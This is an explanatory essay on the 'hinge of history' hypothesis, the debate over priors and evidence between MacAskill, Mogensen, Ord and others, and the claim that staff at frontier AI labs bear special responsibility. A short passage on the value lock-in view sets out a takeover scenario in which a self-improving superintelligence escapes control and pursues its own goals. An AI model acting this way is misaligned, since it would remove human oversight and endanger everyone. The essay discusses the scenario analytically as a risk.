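# The "hinge of history" argument and the responsibility of people working at frontier AI labs

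## What is the claim that we live at the hinge of history?

The hinge of history is a period in which human choices matter far more for the long-run future than choices at other times. The phrase comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017), who thought humanity was living through such a period. Philosophers now call that view the hinge of history hypothesis. *Hinge of history*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists Parfit, the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Holden Karnofsky as open supporters of the hypothesis, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as authors whose work arguably implies it.

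Many of the people who build advanced AI hold some version of the view, because they expect AI to determine how the long-run future goes. If the long-run future does depend on these years and on this technology, then the people building AI would seem to have an unusual responsibility to the rest of the world. A person can accept some steps of this inference and reject others.

### Parfit and Sagan

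*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) traces the claim through three statements Parfit made over thirty-one years. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called the part of moral theory that deals with future generations the most important part, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history." He used the phrase "hinge of history" in *On What Matters* (2011), citing the speed of change over the last two centuries and the powers people would soon have to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He wrote that if humanity acted wisely for the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

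He went further at the Oxford Union in 2015, saying it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe held no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans could found a galaxy-wide civilisation, which might last for billions of years and give its members much better lives than most people have had. The present might then be the most critical period in the history of the universe, he said, because "we could blow it, we could end it."

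Parfit did little to defend these very large claims. MacAskill observed that Parfit simply asserted the point in his writing while discussing other things. The one argument MacAskill found is in the 2015 talk, and it does not involve AI. Parfit said that several things could end human history soon, such as a very large asteroid, though he thought nuclear war probably was not one of them. He argued that settling other worlds would guard against many of these dangers, so the period will become less critical once people have spread out.

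The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) argued the case more fully in *Pale Blue Dot*. "Our leverage on the future is high just now," he wrote, and by "now" he meant the few centuries centred on the year in which the reader opens the book. He argued that a species has for the first time become able to wipe itself out by its own actions, and that in the same few centuries it has become able to travel to other planets. Someone who landed on Earth at a random moment in its past or future would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting those centuries, or roughly 450 years out of 4.5 billion.

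Sagan imagined that species on many worlds discover science and make inventions that can alter their whole planet. Each species then either limits the use of these inventions and survives what he called the "time of perils", or perishes. His list of dangers included fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, engineered disease and the technology for moving asteroids. It did not include AI, though he expected that people would discover further dangers of their own making. MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit. Parfit's 1984 sentence predates *Pale Blue Dot* by ten years, so any influence must either have come from Sagan's earlier work or appear in Parfit's later statements.

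### A time of perils, or a lock-in of values

MacAskill thinks two worldviews underlie the claim, and both assume longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral concern, or the main one. The case for longtermism is mostly about scale. The Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years, and a civilisation in space could last longer, so nearly all the people who will ever live may be still to come. Anyone who gives those lives equal weight will care a great deal about events that could prevent or ruin that whole future. An existential risk is the risk of such an event, either human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

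On the time-of-perils view, existential risk is unusually high now. The period began with nuclear weapons, and synthetic biology will soon add pathogens that could kill everyone. AI is another dangerous invention, perhaps the worst. On this view, the risk will fall within a few centuries, either because people become wise enough to manage their technology or because they live on enough planets that no single disaster can reach them all.

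The later fall in risk matters as much as the present danger. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in ten in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive about nine more centuries, and halving the risk this century adds only half a century to that. But if the risk drops to almost nothing after this century, and humanity can expect a million more centuries if it survives, the same halving adds fifty thousand centuries. MacAskill noted that if the risk will be higher still at some later date, that date may matter more than ours. He also noted that if nobody can do anything about the risk, the claim may be of historical interest but gives no guidance about what to do.

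AI is central to the value lock-in view, which holds that some technology will let whoever is in control when it arrives keep their values in force indefinitely, and so steer everything that comes after. MacAskill associates this view mainly with Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of AI. In their version, the technology is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

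In their story, somebody builds an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, so the gains compound, and within days or weeks it may surpass all of humanity combined. Nobody can then stop it, and its goals determine what happens to every resource within reach, on Earth and beyond. Human preferences govern the future only if its makers managed to align it, which means giving it goals that match human values. Bostrom made the claim cautiously, writing that the first superintelligence "might well" gain a decisive advantage. He thought that a wide range of outcomes, from extremely good to as bad as extinction, had a significant chance.

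The two pictures are compatible, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would fit both. But in a time of perils the danger is that humanity comes to an end, whereas lock-in could also produce a long, populous future governed by bad values. The pictures also differ in timescale, which may matter more for people at AI companies, because a hinge lasting three hundred years would not make any one working life very special. Parfit and Sagan spoke of a few centuries, while on the lock-in picture almost everything important happens within a few decades, or a century at most.

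Someone doesn't have to be a longtermist to find either picture alarming, because an event that ended humanity would kill the eight billion people now alive. Longtermists believe that the loss of future generations would be even greater.

### Dangerous, pivotal, influential

People who call a time "important" or "critical" may mean that it is dangerous, that it is pivotal because what happens then will greatly affect the long-term future, or that a person living then can knowingly do a great deal to shape that future. These meanings are easy to confuse. A century of plague may be terrible to live through but have no effect on the next million years. A peaceful century in which people wrote a permanent constitution for the whole species would be pivotal without being dangerous. People may also live at a time that is both dangerous and pivotal but be unable to change the outcome, as they would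 be if an asteroid were approaching and they had no way to deflect it.

MacAskill distinguishes being pivotal from being influential. A hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the entire future of the human race, but could not have known it, would be pivotal without being influential. MacAskill defines the *influentialness* of a time as the amount of expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly, rather than investing the money for later use or spending time recruiting more altruists. The expected good is the sum of the good in each possible result, weighted by its probability. Influentialness depends on what people can do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and could have discouraged him from entering politics, was highly influential even if they let the chance pass.

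MacAskill applied the measure to people as well as times. A farmer in the rural Central African Republic may live in the most influential century ever and still have no access to its opportunities. This refinement is important to the question of responsibility because it lets someone move from claiming that a period matters to claiming that particular people in it do.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, saw a problem with the definition. Strictly speaking, ignorance does not reduce the good that the hunter-gatherer *could* do, only the likelihood that he would choose to do it. Mogensen considered revising the definition to measure how much good a person would have done if they had tried to do the most good. This test uses the person's own beliefs to predict what they would have chosen and our beliefs to judge its value. By this measure the hunter-gatherer has little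 influence, as MacAskill intended.

Mogensen also objected that MacAskill had assessed a different claim from Parfit's, namely that we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. That wording takes humanity's survival for granted, while for Parfit the hinge is a time when survival is especially uncertain. MacAskill had said that he was not interpreting Parfit. He wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for a better opportunity later, and he concluded that his version of the hinge claim is quite unlikely to be true.

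Someone working on AI can't postpone the decision whether to release a particular model this spring in the way a donor can save money for a better century. Their duties seem to depend less on whether some later period will matter more than ours, and more on whether a great deal depends on AI now and whether they can know this and act on it.

### What the builders of AI say about their own moment

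A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The word "lab" is slightly misleading, since these are businesses with mass-market products. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such companies control large data centres, train the frontier models and know best how to use them, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He ranked AI companies below governments among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward for him to say. By his account, two US state transparency laws, SB 53 and RAISE, do not apply to companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, which gives a rough marker of size.

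Amodei's essay is the fullest statement of the hinge claim by the head of a lab. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei takes his title from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He believes that humanity is now entering this "rite of passage". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January he thought such a system might be one or two years away, though possibly much further.

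Amodei's essay contains both of MacAskill's pictures, the time of perils and lock-in. Near the end, Amodei imagines thousands of worlds on which a species survives industrialisation and nuclear weapons and then meets "the hardest and final challenge", making machines that think. This is Sagan's time of perils with AI added as the last danger. Elsewhere he fears a global totalitarian dictatorship, and that whoever first has AI that builds the next generation of AI could gain a runaway lead. In those cases humans would cause the lock-in using obedient machines, so lock-in does not depend on an AI escaping control. He also says that doom is not inevitable, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

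Other leaders make claims of varying strength. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the rest of the decade would likely be "the decisive period" for whether the technology empowers individuals or replaces large parts of society. This is a much smaller claim than that the fate of the universe is at stake. In OpenAI's *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman expected power either to gather in a few companies that control superintelligence or to spread widely among people. He added that the future, like the present, would be neither all good nor all bad, which is hard to reconcile with the more extreme versions of lock-in. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further in September 2026. According to Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026), he called this a crucial moment and, though he said nobody knows for certain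 what comes next, expected people to look back on it as the dawn of the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world faster than anyone can foresee.

Hassabis was responding to a new essay by Amodei that asked for slower development. Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, also supported that call, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. So these rivals agree at least that the pace of these few years matters a great deal.

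None of this is strong evidence that the claim is true, because a company stands to gain if the public believes its product will remake the world. It is better evidence of how these people understand their own work. That understanding has moral weight of its own, because an executive who has published 20,000 words on the stakes cannot plead ignorance as the hunter-gatherer could.

### From the hinge to responsibility

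The argument that leads from the hinge of history to the duties of people at frontier labs has five steps:

1. The present period is pivotal: what happens now will shape the long-run future far more than what happens at most other times.
2. AI is what makes it pivotal.
3. People who work at frontier labs have unusual influence over how AI turns out.
4. Having such influence over an outcome, or taking part in bringing it about, creates duties.
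5. So people who work at frontier labs carry a special responsibility, beyond what everyone owes.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims of fact and forecast, but step 4 is a moral principle, which no forecast could establish. Someone could accept that we live at a hinge but deny that AI is the reason. If an engineered pandemic were the event most likely to decide the future, the same reasoning would apply to virologists. Someone could also accept all the claims about AI but doubt that an ordinary engineer has more influence over it than the farmer does.

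The "or" in step 4 also joins two different grounds for the duty. A government regulator may have great influence over AI without building any, while a junior programmer helps to build it but may have hardly any influence. Someone who bases the duty on helping to build AI can rely less on steps 1 and 2, because people who help to make a dangerous product bear some responsibility for it in any century, and living at the hinge only means that more is at stake.

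"Responsibility" in step 5 also has two meanings. It can mean a duty to do or take care of something, as a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers during a shift, or it can mean blame for something already done. An engineer who joined a lab last week may owe the public a good deal and have nothing yet to answer for, while one who retired years ago may have much to answer for but no power left to change anything. If the five steps hold, they show that people have duties. Whether someone is to blame also depends on what they did, what they knew at the time and what else they could have done.

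Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used both ideas within a few lines of *Import AI 477* (2026). In October 2026 he gave a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, urging economists and policymakers to expect rapid change. When he introduced the text to his newsletter's readers, he wrote that the early stages of the singularity had evidently begun, and that he was helping to cause events in AI as well as narrating them. He said he took his responsibility extremely seriously and was trying to be clear about his "culpability".

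## How unlikely is it that we live at the most influential time?

MacAskill argues that we are so unlikely to live at the most influential time that no existing argument, about AI or anything else, comes close to showing that we do. His case concerns step 1 of the hinge of history argument, the claim that the present is pivotal, and uses hardly any facts about technology. He starts from the number of people who may one day live and works out the chance that the most influential of them are alive today.

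### Spending now or later

MacAskill's measure, influentialness, comes from the practical question of when a donor who wants to improve the long-run future should spend their money. At 5% a year after inflation, a sum invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold. The world economy will grow too, so it may be fairer to look at the sum as a share of the world's wealth. If the return exceeds economic growth by one percentage point, that share becomes about seven times as large over the same period. A delay of two centuries matters very little if civilisation may last for billions of years, so he thinks longtermists should invest unless they have a special reason not to.

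Exceptional opportunities today would be a reason to spend now rather than invest. In a model by the economist Philip Trammell, the good that money does at a given time depends on how much people spend, how quickly returns diminish, and a scale factor for how good the opportunities are, which is that time's influentialness. Leaving diminishing returns aside, a donor who could turn one pound now into 17,000 pounds in two centuries should still spend it now if a pound does more than 17,000 times as much good today as it will then.

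The good in question is the good that the person deciding now expects, even if whoever spends the money later will know more. Suppose you have a 60% chance of finding the right use for some money and a person in the future would have an 80% chance. If the right use is worth one unit of good and any other use is worth nothing, you should pass the money on, and it would be worth giving up as much as 0.2 units to do so. People who understand the world better than we do may therefore be more influential than we are, even if their opportunities are no better. MacAskill builds on this in his other argument against the hinge claim, which is that influence has grown along with knowledge so far, and he expects that to continue.

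His version of the hinge claim is that we are among the "very most influential" of an astronomical number of people, which he suggests reading as the top million. He guesses that Parfit would have given this more than a 10% chance of being true, and he also uses 10% as the level of belief when he works out how much evidence the claim needs.

### One in a million trillion

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before looking at the evidence. MacAskill sets his using the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should start by reasoning as if you were a random member of all the people who ever live. If *m* people out of *n* have some property, your prior chance of having it is *m*/*n*. For example, if all you know about yourself is that you are one of Scotland's 5.4 million people, your chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

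To apply the rule he needs a figure for the people still to come. The Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With a billion people per century, roughly a tenth of the present level, that makes 10,000 trillion people. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars, and settling one in a thousand of them at the same density would multiply the total by a hundred million, to a trillion trillion, or 10²⁴. So the prior chance of being in the top million is

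10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 1 / 10¹⁸,

or one in a million trillion. This is about the chance of dealing a royal flush three times running. Not much hangs on the exact population. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is still 1 in 100 million, which MacAskill compares to winning the lottery.

Philosophers dispute the self-sampling rule. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends its main rival, the self-indication assumption, on which your own existence is evidence that many people exist, because a universe with more people is more likely to contain you. The paper argues that every other view leads to the doomsday argument, which infers that humanity will probably end soon because otherwise we would be implausibly early. MacAskill also accepts the self-indication assumption and sees no conflict with his version of self-sampling, which covers only where you are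 likely to be within a possible world and leaves open how much weight each possible world should get.

### Fishiness and evidence

A tiny prior probability isn't enough on its own to reject a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but someone who sees the cards dealt face up should still believe the order they see.

But suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the diamonds, and so on. A shuffled pack is as unlikely to produce this order as any other, but now there is another possible explanation, that nobody shuffled. Even if you had given that only a one in a million chance, it is far more likely than 1 in 10⁶⁸, and an unshuffled pack could easily come out in order. A jumbled sequence has no such alternative explanation. MacAskill calls a claim *fishy* when it is improbable and some fairly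 plausible mistake would produce the same appearance.

He thinks the hinge claim is fishy because bad reasoning could easily lead people to believe it. Nearby events are more vivid than distant ones, people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high, and nobody has a good record of judging which events will matter to history. To use invented numbers, if the prior probability of living at the hinge were 1 in 100 million, everyone who lived there realised it, and only one in a thousand other careful thinkers wrongly concluded that they did too, mistaken believers would outnumber correct ones by 100,000 to one.

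The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds you started with by the Bayes factor gives the odds you should end with. Going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. (A footnote in his chapter defines the Bayes factor as the odds after the evidence, but his figure only makes sense on the usual definition.) A randomised trial that just reaches the normal threshold for statistical significance has a factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for a time of perils or a coming lock-in are informal and concern events that haven't happened. They don't generally rest on data or on a well-understood mechanism, and few outside critics had examined them in depth when MacAskill wrote. He could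 not see why anyone should give them three million times the weight of a well-run trial.

In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin objected that with such a low prior, someone in the room as a nuclear war was about to start would have to conclude that they were hallucinating. MacAskill answered that people move from astronomically small priors to confident beliefs all the time. He said that a US president whose country had just built an artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would have extremely strong evidence of living at the hinge, but that nobody had evidence like that in January 2020.

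### Averaging over short futures

MacAskill's wording assumes that humanity will last for a very long time. Mogensen pointed out that if we knew this version of the claim was true, we would therefore have no urgent reason to reduce the risk of extinction this century. Mogensen suggested saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe while also thinking that humanity may well die out soon.

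The repair changes how the prior is calculated. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. If you knew *N*, your prior chance of being in the top million would be 1/*N*. Since you don't, you have to calculate 1/*N* for each possible future and average the results, weighted by each future's probability. This average is E(1/*N*). It can be very different from 1/E(*N*), which you get by averaging the populations first and then dividing. Mogensen found something like the second calculation in an early draft of MacAskill's argument.

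Take just two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, so that *N* is 7,700, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people will live, so that *N* is 10¹⁸. The average population is enormous, and 1/E(*N*) comes to roughly one in a million trillion, as before. But the average of the two chances is

0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10¹⁸ ≈ 1/77,000.

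The long future adds almost nothing to this sum. Any other futures could only increase it, so a 10% chance that we are the last generation is enough to make the prior at least 1 in 77,000. As Mogensen pointed out, that is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure. Moving from that prior to a 10% belief requires a Bayes factor of about 8,550, instead of 10 million or more. People get evidence that strong in ordinary life, for instance whenever a stranger tells them an uncommon surname.

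MacAskill's claim is about people, so his prior combines the chance that our time is special with the chance that *you* are. Much of the remaining improbability comes from the second. The figure of 1 in 77,000 is one in ten multiplied by 1 in 7,700, which is the chance that a randomly chosen living person is among the million most influential people now alive. A head of government knows that they are among that million, and the head of a large AI company might reasonably think so too.

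MacAskill could try to restore his low prior by including people who lived before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen gave two reasons why this doesn't help. Donors can't send money to the past, so only the comparison with later people affects their decision. MacAskill also believes that we are more influential than earlier generations, so he can hardly reject that claim as too improbable.

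A more serious worry about the reply is that, in the example above, all but about one part in ten trillion of the probability comes from the future in which humanity dies out with the present generation. There we rank among the most influential people only because nobody comes after us. William Kiely had already raised a similar point in the comments on MacAskill's original 2019 post. He argued that the most influential century from now on must come before extinction, so the chance that it is this one is at least the chance that humanity dies out this century. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that he wasn't comfortable with how his priors handled extinction. He agreed that we might well be the most influential people in some short future, but called this "not that interesting". Longtermists care about the cases where success would lead to a vast future, and in those cases his original odds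 still apply.

This answer seems half right. If something unstoppable kills everyone, the people alive at the time had no special influence, and a prior shouldn't give them credit just for being last. But humanity might also die out this century from something that people could have stopped. Those people would have had enormous influence and wasted it, and setting aside every short future leaves them out. Parfit was worried about this case. Mogensen's figure has the opposite fault. It counts preventable and unpreventable extinctions alike, so it doesn't measure how much influence we have either. He has still shown that a very low prior doesn't follow from a large expected population.

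His correction still holds under the self-indication assumption, which MacAskill accepts. That assumption gives a possible world extra weight in proportion to its population. On its own, this weighting would make the long future almost certain in the two-future example and return the answer to the tiny 1/E(*N*). But we also know that we are alive now. Everyone in the count is alive now if the future is short, and almost nobody is if it is long, so this knowledge favours the short future by exactly as much as the extra weight favoured the long one. The probabilities return to 10% for the short future and 90% for the long one, and the chance of being in the top million is again at least 1 in 77,000. That leaves open how likely it is that, if the future is long, its most influential people are alive today.

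### Does coming early make people influential?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) argued in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that most of the apparent improbability comes from our being early. Someone picked at random from a trillion trillion people has a one in ten trillion chance of being among the first hundred billion. But if humanity has a future that large, we are among the first hundred billion or so, and we know this without any argument about AI. Suppose the million most influential people all belong to that early group. Each early person then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. Being early therefore accounts for thirteen of the eighteen zeros in MacAskill's figure.

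Shlegeris therefore recommended judging the idea that early times are especially influential as if we didn't know which time we lived in. Judged that way, it doesn't seem extraordinary. The first humans were few, and a volcanic eruption might have killed them all. If people later spread through space, most of them will live too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. Something like Sagan's time of perils may come in between. He thought that anyone who still insists we can't be in an exceptional position should conclude that we aren't really early, perhaps because humanity has no long future, or we live in a simulation, or we are deeply confused. None of these possibilities would show that people who really are early lack influence.

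He also used the argument against investing. If money can compound for many centuries, then anyone who lives early enough to start saving is also in an exceptional position, able to do far more good than almost everyone else who will ever live. MacAskill doesn't contradict himself, because his definition of influentialness excludes the results of investment. But a donor who finds it fishy that they could have vast influence by spending should be equally suspicious of the idea that they could have it by saving.

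Toby Ord thinks the prior should give earlier centuries a higher chance of being the most influential. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he objected to spreading probability evenly over a very long stretch of time. A prior over all whole numbers can't give each one the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 100%, so it has to tail off. If we then learn that humanity will last for at most a certain number of centuries, he thinks we should cut off the tail and rescale the rest, instead of making every remaining century equally likely.

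He also gave a reason specific to hinges, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. Some events that would make a century the most important one, such as extinction, can happen only once. Another is reaching what Ord calls existential security, a state in which humanity has learned to keep such risks very low for good. If an event of this kind has the same chance of occurring in every century until it happens, it is more likely to occur in an early century than in any particular later one, because it can occur in the later one only if it hasn't already happened.

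Nobody knows the chance per century. Ord's method is based on Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never been observed. Under this rule, after *n* periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this one is roughly 1 in 2,000. But Ord prefers to count people, and about 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. That means about nineteen groups the size of the present population have already lived and died, so the chance is 1 in 21, close to Ord's figure of one in twenty. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that Ord had used a similar rule, the Jeffreys prior, which would roughly halve both estimates.

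Ord thinks a prior of one in a million "proves too much". If extinction this century would make it the most important century, then the prior also implies that extinction this century is almost impossible, based only on a guess about how many centuries there could be. Ord told 80,000 Hours that even someone who is 90% confident in MacAskill's model and 10% confident in Ord's should mix the two, which would give a prior of about 1 in 200.

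MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring. He agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he wants to weigh the reasons for this as evidence instead of building them into the prior. He also objects that Ord's answer depends heavily on whom you count, and would change if you started with the first mammals instead of the first humans. Without further adjustment, Ord's approach gives inconsistent probabilities to different hypotheses, and it treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives such as "funniest". It also implies that the hinge was very probably in the past, because under Laplace's rule the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is only about 1 in 2,000.

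The complaint about whom to count seems fair, since Ord's own answer rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20 when he counts people instead of centuries. The complaint about the past is weaker for extinction, because nobody would be alive to see that it had already happened. It is stronger for turning points that people survive, such as the founding of a religion that shapes everything afterwards.

The choice of prior may matter less in practice than the argument about it suggests. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that it makes little difference whether you start from one in a million or one in a trillion, because learning that you live early, in a small population and on a single planet should change your estimate by a correspondingly large amount. After accounting for such facts, he put his own probability between 0.1% and 1%. Ord's mixed figure of 1 in 200, or 0.5%, is near the middle of that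 range. Ord himself would go higher, but a disagreement between 0.5% and 5% is very different from one about a probability of a millionth of a trillionth.

### The most influential, or only very influential

Step 1 of the argument for special responsibility requires only that choices now matter far more than choices at most other times. Someone can believe this without claiming to be among the million most influential people in history. By the self-sampling rule, the prior chance of being in the most influential thousandth of people is 1 in 1,000 however many people there will be, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 111 would raise it to 10%. The base-rate argument is therefore a fairly weak objection to this claim, though it is a very strong objection to the boldest form of the hinge claim.

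MacAskill considered this retreat and didn't like it, partly because believers in lock-in can't make it. If superintelligence settles everything that comes afterwards, nobody later could be as influential as the people who shape it. So anyone who can't accept that we are the most influential people ever has to reject the view that lock-in is happening in our time. They could still think that AI is one of several great turning points, but that view might call for different actions.

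His other reason concerns donors. If a later time will be even more influential than the present, the obvious plan is to save the money for then, even if the present is enormously influential. Saving for later works for money and, to some extent, for building a movement of people who share the donor's aims, but it doesn't work for an engineer's decision about whether to release a model.

Greg Lewis, another commenter on the 2019 post, pointed out that even a donor only has to compare the present with the times to which they can pass money, which may stretch no further than the next thousand years or so. MacAskill agreed and stated a narrower claim, that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years. There might be a hundred billion such people. The prior probability of being among the million most influential would then be 1 in 100,000, and raising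 it to 10% would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11,000.

He finds this much more plausible than the original but still doubts it. The features that make our time unusual, such as rapid economic growth and a civilisation confined to one planet, may well last another few centuries, so they give little reason to prefer this century to the next. He also warns against assuming that a fund can't last longer than a thousand years. One that did might own a significant share of the world's wealth, so even a small chance of that could be worth a lot.

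In the interview, Wiblin raised a further worry of Lewis's with MacAskill. If the prior is so low that nobody's confidence in living at the hinge ever rises above about 1%, people who wait to be sure will never act, even when the hinge arrives. MacAskill agreed that people shouldn't need high confidence before they act. He told Wiblin and Harris that donors should compare their confidence now with the confidence they could expect to have in 20 or 50 years. He objected only to putting everything into the present, because someone who reaches 1% today has a good chance of reaching 1% again within a century. He expected the best plan to be for longtermists to spend some of their money every year and save the rest.

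## Does the progress of AI show that these years are the hinge?

Good enough evidence can overcome a very low prior. Even in 2022, MacAskill accepted two facts as evidence for the hinge claim: humanity lives on a single planet, and its economy is growing too fast for the growth to last. He thought these facts gave reason to believe that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but they don't show that those people are alive now. People who think AI makes this the hinge are trying to narrow that period to a few decades.

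### One planet and a fast economy

The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. If it grew by only 2% a year for the next 10,000 years, it would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size or, as MacAskill puts it, 10¹⁹ times today's economy for every atom in the galaxy. That is impossible, so growth has to slow down, and if humanity has a long future, very few of its people will have lived while growth was this fast.

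Fast growth matters because it brings inventions quickly. If the future depends on how people manage a few critical technologies, such as AI or some especially dangerous weapon, one of them is more likely to appear in a century with many inventions than in one with few. MacAskill thought this was the strongest argument for the hinge. Even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

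Ten thousand years is a long time, though, and MacAskill also pointed out that fast growth can reduce influence. People who care about the distant future have an advantage in slow projects that nobody else will fund, and such projects are hard to plan when nobody can predict the technology.

Living on one planet might give people influence because a single disaster could reach everybody. Civilisation is also tiny compared with what it could become, so any sum of money or group of people makes up a larger share of the whole now than it would later. People can also communicate with each other almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest other star would take about four years. MacAskill put most weight on how small civilisation is, and thought this should considerably raise our estimate of how much influence people have today.

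He thought Parfit had overstated the danger of having only one planet. The risk from an asteroid collision is about one in a hundred million a year, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it coming from misaligned superintelligence, which a colony on another planet would do little to stop. Growth could also slow and keep people on Earth, within easy reach of one another, for tens of thousands of years.

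### Will later people know better?

MacAskill's other argument against the hinge claim doesn't rely on a prior. People's ability to do good has grown over time, mainly because they have gained knowledge and opportunities, and both should keep growing. So if we pass our money on to people in the future, they will probably be able to do more good with it than we can.

MacAskill's main example is a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. This person didn't know about most of the threats to human survival and could have done nothing about them. They also thought that women and people of other religions counted for less, and they accepted slavery and torture, so we would much rather they left their fortune to us than spent it on their own idea of a good cause. The gap between us and people in 1920 or 1970 is smaller, but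 MacAskill thinks we still understand more than they did. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book.

He expects our descendants to find similar gaps in what we know. We can't say how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how well civilisation would recover from a catastrophe, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous good. If we are wrong enough about morality, even our best-intended efforts could do harm. But he doesn't think donors should save forever, since learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits has less of the future left to affect.

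Mogensen found this surprising, because earlier people can affect everything later people do, but not the reverse. The explanation has to be that MacAskill counts only the good people can do by spending directly and leaves out what they can do by investing. Mogensen couldn't tell where MacAskill draws the line between the two. MacAskill says that using your time to recruit altruists is investing, but he also suggests that someone in 1600 might have had great influence by shaping the values of the age, which seems to count as direct spending. It is hard to see why winning people over to altruism should be different from winning them over to some other good cause. Defining investing as using resources for a distant benefit wouldn't help, because longtermists do nearly everything for distant benefits, so almost nothing they do would count as spending.

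Mogensen also thought that MacAskill was looking at the wrong trend. MacAskill gives evidence only about how much good people can do by spending. Even if that has risen steeply for centuries, a donor would have no reason to prefer investing if the good people can do by investing has risen just as fast.

The inductive argument also assumes that later people will still have something important to decide. If AI locks in somebody's values this century, our descendants may know far more than we do but be unable to use that knowledge. AI could also bring the knowledge much sooner. If people can get much better advice in ten years, the sensible response to our ignorance is to keep the big decisions open until then, rather than to save money for two centuries.

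### Karnofsky's most important century

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, made the case for AI as the hinge in *The "most important century" blog post series*, written in 2021 for his blog, Cold Takes. He starts with how strange the long-run future could be. People might one day make "digital people", conscious minds in software that could be copied and run at different speeds. A civilisation of such minds might have no disease or poverty, or a few of its members might hold absolute power over the rest. Either way, it could spread through the galaxy and last for a very long time.

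Karnofsky next argues that this future could come soon. For most of history, more food led to more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas led to more food. This loop made growth speed up until a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. An AI that could do research, which Karnofsky calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), would restore the loop, because resources can buy more AIs. Taken literally, standard economic models then imply that productivity would go to infinity this century.

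He then argues that PASTA will more likely than not arrive this century. When he wrote, no AI model had been even 1% as big as a human brain, measured by the computations it performs. But he expected that by 2100 developers could afford to train a model using as many computations as all the animal brains in history performed. A survey of AI researchers gave similar dates. He admitted that AI forecasting was not yet a proper field and had no expert consensus like the one on climate change.

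Many readers find this too wild to believe, and Karnofsky replies that every alternative is wild too. Even if people start to settle the galaxy in 100,000 years instead of this century, we still live in the very short period in which it goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. This is a good answer to someone who rejects the claim only because it would put us in an extraordinary position. But like the argument from growth, it leaves us with an extraordinary era of 100,000 years, and only the forecast about AI narrows that to this century.

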